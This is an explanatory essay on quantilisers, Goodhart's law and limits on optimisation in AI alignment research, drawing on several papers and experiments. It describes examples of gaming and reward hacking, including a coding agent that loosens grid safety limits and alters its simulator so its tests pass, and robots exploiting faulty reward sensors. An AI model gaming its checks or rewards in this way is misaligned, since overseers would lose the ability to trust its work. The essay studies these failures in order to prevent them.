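An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its proxy score and its resemblance to people may lack similar protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that it may settle on a single action. When actions vary continuously, like the force on a robot's joint, the base distribution usually gives any exact action a probability of zero. The ceiling on that action's probability is then also zero, so an agent that always chooses it exceeds the ceiling, and the possible hidden loss has no limit.

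### Choosing q

The proof works for any q, so somebody has to choose one. Suppose the traders' plans have an average expected profit of $10, and each tenfold cut in q raises the average among the remaining plans by $23. With c still at $1, the designer can guarantee an average net result equal to the profit minus the largest possible hidden cost.

| q | Bits of selection | Expected profit | Bound on expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net result |
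|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | $33 | $10 | $23 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | $56 | $100 | −$44 |
| One in a billion | 29.9 | $217 | $1 billion | About −$1 billion |

The best guarantee in the table is at q = 0.1. Profit rises slowly as q shrinks, while the bound on hidden cost rises in proportion to 1/q, so in an example like this, further selection weakens the guarantee past some point. But the best q depends on c, an average of harms that the designer failed to write down. If c were $10, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be a loss of $67, and the designer would do best to leave q at 1. *MONA* (2025), a paper about stopping AI systems from earning reward in unintended ways, lists quantilisation in a table of alternative methods and gives its shortcoming as the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough".

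An auditor could check q by inspecting the program, which makes it an unusually clear imposed cap, at least for the agent that has it. But another developer can choose a smaller q, and has a reason to because it would bring more profit.

### What the base distribution has to contain

The bound multiplies the harm done by the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if that harm is small. A quantiliser also can't help if the base distribution contains nothing useful. One commenter gave the example of a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. If the base distribution consists of random commands to its motors, nearly all of them leave it twitching on the floor, and q would have to be extremely small to get any coffee. If people steer the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantiliser that keeps the top quarter of their attempts should do better than they do, with only 2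 bits of selection.

A base distribution can also be too narrow. Suppose a machine-learning model predicts human choices so well that it gives one action a probability of 99%. Even if everything in the remaining 1% is better, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will still take the usual action nine times in ten. More accurate imitation can therefore leave less to select from. To get variety, the designer would need to use a distribution over plans a person might have thought of, and separately argue that those plans are safe.

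This requirement limits the use of quantilisers for building a safe superintelligence. Suppose a plan is so far beyond human ability that a team of people would write it once in 2²⁰⁰ attempts. To choose that plan reliably, a quantiliser based on the team needs a q of around 2⁻²⁰⁰, which loosens the bound by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. With q at one in a billion, the agent's plans are about as good as the best the team might produce in a billion attempts. Plans that good, produced at a computer's speed, might be formidable. But the guarantee is strong only for an agent that stays close to human behaviour, and it is unclear whether such an agent could greatly outperform people in nearly every domain.

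### When the proxy can be wrong in both directions

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy never underestimates how good an action is. Carey drops that assumption. He splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. He assumes only that the implicit reward averages at least −c when people choose the action.

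If the implicit reward can be positive but never exceeds some amount b, quantilising still gives the best guarantee among strategies at that level of selection. The largest expected hidden loss grows to

c/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With c at $1, q at 0.01 and b at $5, this comes to $595 instead of $100. The figure is higher because unrecorded gains can offset unrecorded losses in the human average. If 99% of the traders' plans bring an unrecorded gain of $5 and the other 1% bring an unrecorded loss of $595, the average loss is only $1. A quantiliser whose top 1% consists of the losing plans loses $595.

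Carey proves that if hidden losses have a known maximum but hidden gains have none, quantilising never gives the best guarantee. An agent that maximises the proxy can lose no more than the known maximum, and an imitator's expected loss is at most c, so the designer should choose one or the other. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other agent takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. The actions it takes more often might include a huge loss, and those it takes less often a huge gain, which would cancel out in the human average but not in the agent's.

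Actions with far-reaching consequences may well be of this last kind. Taylor considers the possibility that most ordinary actions turn out very good or very bad through butterfly effects (small causes with large, distant consequences), and that a superintelligence could predict which. The good and bad might balance out when people choose the actions, but a quantiliser could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

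In his February 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks designers of a fully general, autonomous task should assume that hidden losses and gains are both unlimited, which leaves imitation as the theoretically safe choice. But he says imitating human reasoning can basically produce only a "speed-superintelligence", a system that thinks like people but faster. Quantilising might still suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough. The people setting the task would have to put everything important into either the explicit reward or their demonstrations, and the agent must not make rare, enormous benefits less frequent. Carey leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions.

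### Many small choices

An agent that quantilises each decision separately can drift far from its base distribution. With q at 0.1, each choice can become at most ten times likelier, but a particular sequence of ten choices can become ten billion times likelier (about 33 bits). If the total damage is just the sum of the damage from each choice, it is still at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. That limit can fail when choices that are harmless alone do damage in combination.

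In Taylor's example, a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could spell out the code of a hostile superintelligence, although no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor doesn't expect quantilising each trade independently to lead to this. Her example shows that a designer can't get a safe bound for the whole sequence just by assuming that the harms of individual actions add up.

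The designer can instead rank whole sequences and keep the top share of those. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, its reward is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. If it keeps the top 12.5% for each number separately, both numbers are at least 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under the base distribution. If it keeps the top 12.5% of pairs, it can name any pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times likelier. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. She found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in a finite environment, so finding such a policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

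But ranking whole sequences leaves little selection for each decision. An agent limited to 30 bits of selection over a thousand decisions averages 0.03 bits per decision, roughly enough to discard the worst 2% of its options each time. It could use more on the decisions that matter most, but only by using less on the others.

### Is a quantiliser just an optimiser with short outputs?

A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argued in 2021 that quantilisers add little to the older idea of controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs. The contributor claimed that a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as a perfect optimiser that can choose only strategies short enough to write in n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting inputs and outputs and had generally found it unsatisfactory,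 so the contributor considered quantilisers a failure.

Suppose the base distribution is something like random computer programs, in which any strategy that takes n bits to write has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾, for some constant k. A quantiliser that keeps only the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ of this distribution can't pick anything that scores lower than the best n-bit strategy, so it does at least as well as the optimiser.

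To show the reverse, the contributor imagines a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantiliser to keep, so the first such draw probably has a number not much larger than 2ⁿ. Writing that number takes about n bits, so an optimiser with slightly more than n bits can use it to name a strategy that the quantiliser might have chosen.

This reasoning looks right as a claim about proxy scores, but it doesn't show that quantilisers fail as a safety measure. The short-output optimiser always takes the same strategy, which had a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ under the base distribution, so its probability has risen by a factor of at most 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Taylor's proof also applies to this optimiser, and if c is small enough, both agents have a useful guarantee. The constant k matters more for harm than for performance, since a k of 20 multiplies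 the bound by about a million.

The main weakness of the short-output optimiser is its base distribution. Nobody has grounds for thinking that random programs do little harm on average, and a short program can be very dangerous. A base distribution of human behaviour is different, because an action that takes only a few bits to describe may still be one that people almost never take. The commenter with the coffee robot suggested that a quantiliser keeping the top quarter of human actions resembles a superintelligence that can send only 2 bits, which serve as the random seed for a simulated human. The superintelligence then chooses among four human attempts, and if these are fresh random draws, no action becomes more than four times as likely as before. Developers do much the same with language models in best-of-n sampling, where they generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

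The commenter also noted that two designs with equivalent outputs might differ in their internal workings. Taylor's bound covers the action the agent takes and assumes that ranking the options does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a short program that scores a thousand trading plans, but less obviously safe for a superintelligence, which might find a way to affect the world through its own hardware while it is still comparing options.

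### Tests in a grid and three games

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied the idea to agents that learn from reward signals. A fault can make the signal misleading in some situations, which they call corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. This differs slightly from Taylor's design, where the cut-off is a share of the base distribution instead of a score.

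They prove a bound for a deliberately easy environment. The agent can reach any state and stay in it, rewards run from 0 to 1, and good states are plentiful, so that at least 10% of states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least 20% have 0.8 or more, and so on. If at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is eventually no more than

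1 − (1 − √f)².

With 0.1% of states corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states pass it, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3.2%, and the average loss is at most about 0.06. Two agents of more conventional design can have a loss close to the maximum of 1 under the same conditions, because they may settle on a corrupt state and stay there. Without assuming an easy environment, Everitt and colleagues obtain a much weaker bound, for an agent they say is unsuitable for practical use.

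They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all of which admit the goal and corrupt tiles and exclude the empty ones. An agent that followed the definition exactly would therefore get the same average reward at every threshold, and the third column gives that average. The other figures are average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps.

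| Goal tiles | Q-learning, a standard method | Quantiliser as defined | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent beat Q-learning throughout, and with two or four goal tiles its results were fairly close to what the theory predicts. With one goal tile and a high threshold, it did far worse than the definition implies, presumably because of how the program approximated the ideal agent. Results also varied widely between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

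Carey's experiments used human demonstrations of three simulated games, with 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. In Mountain Car, the player must drive a car to a finishing line. The proxy rewarded only how far right the car was, and an agent trained to maximise it stayed on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, the player must move a robot forwards without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the optimising agent leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score, while the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimising agent trapped the ball. Carey made each quantiliser by training a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations.

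The quantilisers got more true reward than the optimisers in all three games, but a quantiliser substantially outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, with q at 0.01. In the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's claim in its abstract that quantilising "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. Video Pinball, one of the two games where they did worse, was the only game whose hidden losses met the theorem's conditions, so quantilising should in theory have had its best chance there. Carey notes that his agents had only a sample of human play and only approximated the quantiliser that the theorem describes, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

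There appears to be no published test of a quantiliser on a language model, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantiliser as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could practically build. But building one for short answers looks easy. A program could generate 1,000 answers, score them with a reward model (a second network trained to judge quality) and pick one of the top ten at random.

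The closest recent work is on best-of-n sampling, which always keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this is risky when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, and it subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. Like the quantiliser, this method assumes that a proxy is more reliable near ordinary behaviour, but the paper doesn't test random selection from the top-scoring answers. Such a test would also require an estimate of c, the harm that the language model's ordinary answers already do, because the bound is a multiple of c.

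## Why a proxy goal fails under stronger optimisation

The bound on a quantiliser's damage is a worst case, so a designer can't use it to predict whether selecting harder on the proxy will do harm, or how much selection that would take. Researchers have approached those questions by studying how proxies diverge from goals. In many of their models, raising the proxy advances the goal at first, then stops helping, and in some cases starts to make things worse.

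### Four ways a proxy can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy fails. The simplest, which they call regressional, requires only a noisy measure. If a test score is ability plus luck, an employer who hires the top scorer selects for both, so the recruit will usually be good but not quite as good as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, because the top scorer is still likely to be better than a random applicant.

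In the extremal case, a proxy that works in the range where people observed it fails outside that range. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the pattern near the ground and used it to search for the windiest height would soon reach heights where it no longer applied.

Causal failures happen when acting on the world breaks the link between proxy and goal. A site may be windy enough for windmills until people build so many that they slow the wind. More crudely, a teacher can change the marks in the register, which raises the measure of learning without improving what students know.

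The fourth mechanism, adversarial, involves someone else with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

As optimisation power increases, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Any selection picks up noise, but a search must be fairly powerful to leave the familiar range, and more powerful still to find strategies that deliberately exploit the measure. If the order holds, a designer who has tested a proxy only under weak optimisation has mostly tested it against the mildest fault. But the order is only a rule of thumb and can't be used to set a danger threshold. The cobra breeders, for example, needed only ordinary human cunning to exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant make the more cautious claim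 that the importance of these effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy.

### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can fail without noise or an adversary because it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

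Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

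Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The squares already add up to the limit of 100, so revenue can rise only if another attribute falls. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the system's own score, which counts only revenue and engagement, is 10 at that point and can still rise. The system therefore continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The true total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

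Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

How much the designers lose depends on the minimum, which is zero in the example and leaves them 1.9 points worse off than when they began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, this requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition, since each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the well-being given up for it is worth more.

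The theorem describes only where the robot in the model ends up once it has optimised completely. It therefore applies to any method of optimisation, but it does not show how much optimisation is too much. Kovarik and colleagues note that neither this paper nor the others they survey on Goodhart's law addresses which models would be informative about human extinction.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

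Another group of results treats the proxy as the true goal plus a gap:

M = G + ξ,

where M is the proxy score of an option, G is its true value and ξ is the gap between them. Optimising means keeping only the options whose M is above some bar, and raising the bar. What happens to G depends largely on how often very large gaps occur. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, extreme values quickly become so rare that they hardly matter. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the cost of storm damage, a value twice as large may be only a few times rarer.

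Suppose a college selects students by an exam, and true ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one version of the exam, marking errors follow the same distribution. In the other, the marking is perfect except that a fault adds a random amount between 1,000 and 1,000,000 to one script in 10,000, regardless of who wrote it. The last two columns of the table give the average true ability of the students chosen.

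| Students chosen | Bits of selection | Ordinary marking errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 2.38 | 3.06 |
| Top 0.01% | 13.3 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Top one in a million | 19.9 | 3.50 | 0 |

More selection keeps helping when an exam's errors are ordinary. An exam with rare, enormous errors works better than that one up to the top 0.1%, but at the top 0.01% every student chosen is there because of such an error, and the college does no better than choosing at random. A college that compared the two exams at 10 bits of selection would therefore pick the wrong one for selecting at 14 bits.

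In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove results of this kind for several distributions, mostly assuming that the gap is independent of the true value. They study the correlation between M and G among the options that clear the bar. If both the goal and the gap are normal, this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the gap follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises to a plateau. They call this weak Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, which they call strong Goodhart.

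Among options whose proxy score clears a high bar, the score can be negatively correlated with true value, even though the score is true value plus error. This happens when options that need a larger error to clear the bar also overshoot it by more on average. For example, under one power law, errors above any given size average one and a half times that size. Options with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 100 to clear a bar of 100, so those that clear it score 150 on average. Options with a true value of 10 need an error of only 90, so those that clear the bar average 10 + 135, or 145. The worse options therefore tend to have higher scores. If the errors are exponentially distributed instead, the average overshoot is the same whatever size of error was needed, so the correlation is zero.

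El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how much selection is safe when the gap between proxy and goal may be heavy-tailed. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, a designer should keep at least roughly the top half of the options, which is about 1 bit of selection. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, or just under 3 bits. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the gap is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, their formula implies that the proxy stops being informative at about one option in 50 billion, or 36 bits. So two proxies that are equally correlated with the goal can differ by more than 30 bits in how much optimisation they can safely be used for.

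If the gap is independent of the true value, though, strong Goodhart cancels the gains from earlier selection but does no further harm. A better option always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass can't be worse on average than the whole set. Optimisation can do worse than a random choice only if large gaps occur mainly among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has its thickest tail where the true value is lowest. The expected true value of the selected options then falls without limit as the threshold rises.

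Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption in two cases that they can solve. In one, the goal and the gap are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the gap and c their covariance. For a high bar m, the expected goal is then about

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

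If the goal has a variance of 1, the gap between proxy and goal has a variance of 0.25, and the two have zero covariance, the goal rises by 0.8 for every point the bar on the proxy is raised. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising whenever it varies more than the gap does, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving options fades to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. Even with a thin tail, the goal can fall as the proxy rises if the gap is large and its covariance with the goal is negative enough to outweigh the goal's variance. But such a proxy is bad from the start, and a designer could notice this after very little optimisation.

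In their other case the goal can't go below zero, and the gap is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The expected goal shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where b is now larger for lighter tails. If b is 3, doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and if b is 4, to an eighth. The expected goal falls faster with a lighter tail because a gap of any given size is then a stronger sign of a low true value. So a heavier tail doesn't always mean a worse outcome. A designer would need to know both how often the gap is large and how it depends on the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings nobody has access to either the goal or the gap.

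### How much information a safe objective needs

The tail results take the proxy as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to convey about the true goal for an extremely capable agent to pursue the proxy safely. Their theory covers objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. It excludes training a system to imitate human actions, because that scores the actions themselves.

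One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

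They define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the uninformed baseline, the agent knows nothing about its surroundings or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over, which is useless but harmless. In the second case, a superintelligent robot knows everything about its surroundings, but its goal was chosen without any regard to what the designer wants. It would do everything in its power to bring about whatever that goal ranked highest, which might look nothing like the world as people know it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the expected value to the designer might then be close to zero, far below the uninformed baseline. A catastrophe is an expected value below a safety threshold that lies between these two levels.

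The remaining ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent would succeed in producing it if it tried, averaged over the surroundings it might find itself in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V the safety threshold, and v the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the agent's expected value is at least V, the proxy must carry at least

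(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

bits of information about the true goal. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. With V at 0.5 and v at 0.01 it comes to 2.33 bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the 1/p comes from. In it, there are a million drawers of boxes, and 1% of the boxes in each drawer are safe to open. Only one drawer will unlock, and the designer has to rank all the boxes without knowing which drawer it will be. The agent will then open the highest-ranked box in that drawer. For the agent to have an even chance of opening a safe box, the ranking has to put a safe one on top in about half of all the drawers. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits for each drawer, or at least 2.33 million bits in total.

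| Attainability | Least information the objective must carry |
|---|---|
| One in two | 4.7 bits |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits (about 290 bytes) |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits (about 0.3 megabytes) |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (about 290 gigabytes) |

A safe objective is therefore feasible only if developers can collect enough information to specify it. They often build objectives from human judgments about which of two answers is better, and each judgment carries at most one bit of information. A large company can routinely collect 2.3 million judgments, but collecting 2.3 trillion would mean asking everyone alive nearly 300 questions. These figures are minimums, so an objective built from more judgments could still be unsafe.

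Marklund and colleagues don't measure attainability for any real system. For the coding agent, they suggest that the designer might need a contingency plan of millions or billions of outcomes, which at 2.33 bits each would come to between 0.3 and 290 megabytes. They instead arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But the formula measures the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to write one out in full. For the bracketed part to reach even one terabyte with V at 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That could be true if nearly every possible stream of data were worthless and the designer had no general rule for dismissing the worthless ones, but whether designers have such rules is the weak point of the theorem.

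### When outcomes resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout in one city is bad would not help you judge a blackout in another. People's preferences aren't like this, and neither are objectives trained on examples, which are useful only because they generalise to new cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows partial generalisation. It sorts outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards for different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

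A group should be easier to reach than any one of its members, which would lower the bound. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes are likely to be similarly attainable. In the extreme case, either all of a group's members are within reach or none are, so grouping makes no difference. At the opposite extreme, each member's chance of being within reach is independent of the others'. If a group has a million such members, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one is within reach is about 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes, and the paper gives no evidence about where.

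The bound also depends on the single most attainable group, so one easily reached group is enough to weaken it. According to the paper, a superintelligent coding agent that did nothing would leave the grid running as it does under human management, which counts as safe. If a designer could pick out "everything carries on as before" as one group, an agent could almost always reach it, and the bound would drop to about 2 bits. An objective that ranked this group highest would be safe but useless. The theorem does not distinguish it from an objective that is safe while the agent does something useful, and a useful objective presumably needs much more information.

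No objective of practical size is safe for an agent to optimise perfectly if people's preferences generalise poorly across the outcomes that a very capable agent could produce, and if each kind of outcome is hard to guarantee. The proof assumes that the agent knows its surroundings completely and finds the best policy for its proxy. This puts the agent at the limit of optimisation, like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

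### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues have a separate theorem, Goldilocks' Law, for weaker agents. The agent starts from the uninformed baseline, choosing at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, but is penalised for KL divergence from that baseline. The parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the baseline, and as λ grows it behaves increasingly like a perfect optimiser of the proxy.

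According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the baseline. The only condition is that some baseline policies have a chance of being truly better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain.

The proof covers only the first small increase in λ from zero. It builds a proxy by scaling the true reward down by a factor η and adding random noise unrelated to it. Shrinking η can make the proxy arbitrarily uninformative about the true reward. The expected true value initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the baseline policies, and the theorem requires only that this rate be above zero. If the baseline consists of two equally likely policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η at 0.1 the rate is 0.001 per unit of λ.

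This is much weaker than the abstract's claim that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem sets no minimum on the improvement, which might be tiny, and doesn't specify how large λ can get before the improvement disappears. It also relies on a chosen, well-behaved proxy whose errors are pure noise, whereas a designer has to use whatever proxy is available. Goldilocks' Law shows that a safe and useful level of optimisation can exist, but not how to find it.

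### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out where a proxy will fail. They observe that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because models are finite, data are limited and training stops before it reaches the best solution. The objective is itself only a proxy for the true goal, so there is always a gap between that goal and what the model optimises. The tail results imply that the consequences depend on the gap's tail, but nobody can work out what that tail looks like, because nobody can write the true goal down mathematically.

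An administrator who checks 1,000 random scripts from the college's exam has a 90% chance of finding no misread score, and would reasonably report that the marking is excellent. The misread scores matter only when the college selects so hard that the candidates who received them fill its places. Evidence gathered under weak optimisation comes mostly from the middle of the distribution, but the point at which the proxy fails depends on the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a related worry about testing algorithms on fixed datasets. A deployed recommender changes its users' tastes, and this feedback may produce heavy tails that no fixed dataset would contain.

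Breaking points can sometimes be measured, because people can often judge a particular outcome without a formula for what they value. A tutor, for example, can tell after an hour's conversation that a student with a score of 600,000 isn't a genius. Where mistakes do little harm, a developer can increase the optimisation pressure until results get worse and then back off. Experiments on reward models do this, using a stand-in for the true goal. The method fails where the first mistake would be a catastrophe, which is the situation Maier and colleagues have in mind.

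They also claim that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This claim is harder to accept, because if nobody can know the shape of the tail, they can't know that it is heavy, and the theorems cited cover only particular families of distributions. The claim is better read as a reason for caution than as a forecast.

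Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, perhaps by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. But setting a margin requires an estimate of the breaking point, as in choosing the length of a cryptographic key, and by their own argument nobody has one. A developer who stops early therefore can't tell whether it was early enough. A quantiliser's bound holds wherever the breaking point is, provided somebody can estimate the harm in the base distribution. For other designs, it may be impossible to locate the danger threshold for a given proxy until somebody has crossed it, which also makes it harder to defend the claim that AI will stay below it.

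### Changing the goal along the way

All of this assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual feedback could change the outcome. A designer could correct the agent while watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues about people's wishes from its surroundings. In the version with the drawers, a designer who could wait until one drawer unlocked would only have to find a safe box in that drawer, which might take 2 or 3 bits instead of 2.3 million. The designer would still have to recognise a safe box before the agent opened it. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual feedback averts catastrophe to future work.

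Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved a result of this kind for their own model. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective made up of the attributes that matter most at that moment. For the recommender, this would mean dropping revenue from the objective once well-being had fallen far enough to matter more. They show that around almost any state there is a region in which every gain in such an objective also benefits the person. If the robot can't leave that region before the next revision, each round leaves the person better off.

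The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources, meaning that it lowers an attribute omitted from its objective only as far as doing so benefits the objective. Otherwise, it could destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a minute gain in revenue, and switching it off at once would give the best guarantee. The robot's speed must also be limited. If the safe region extends one unit in every direction and the person revises the objective every ten days, the robot may change the world by at most a tenth of a unit a day. A robot ten times as fast would need a new objective every day, and one a million times as fast would need one about every second.

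Another remedy in the same paper is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its objective leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, however fast the robot optimises, and combining this rule with regular revisions of the objective leads to the best possible state. However, the robot would have to keep many things unchanged that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

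Feedback thus replaces a limit on how hard the system optimises with a limit on how quickly it changes the world relative to how quickly people can correct it. Somebody still has to enforce that limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to adjust its objective, a condition they assume holds in their model.

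## Penalties and early stopping in trained models

Companies that train chatbots already limit optimisation, because a language model optimised too hard for a learned proxy can end up writing nonsense. They usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starting with a base model trained to predict text. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

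The standard cap is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training maximises

average score − β × D(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible solution, in which the probability of each answer x is proportional to

π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the answer's score. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers are plain ones that score 1, and 1% are flattering ones that score 3. With β at 1, the ideal solution flatters 7% of the time. With β at 0.5 it flatters 36% of the time, and at 0.25, 97%.

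Developers can also leave out the penalty and stop training early. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, needs no further training of the language model. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if no two answers ever tie, but a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero whatever n is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Best-of-16 comes to 1.8 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to 10. Each extra nat takes nearly three times as many answers, so the computation required makes it hard to over-optimise with best-of-n.

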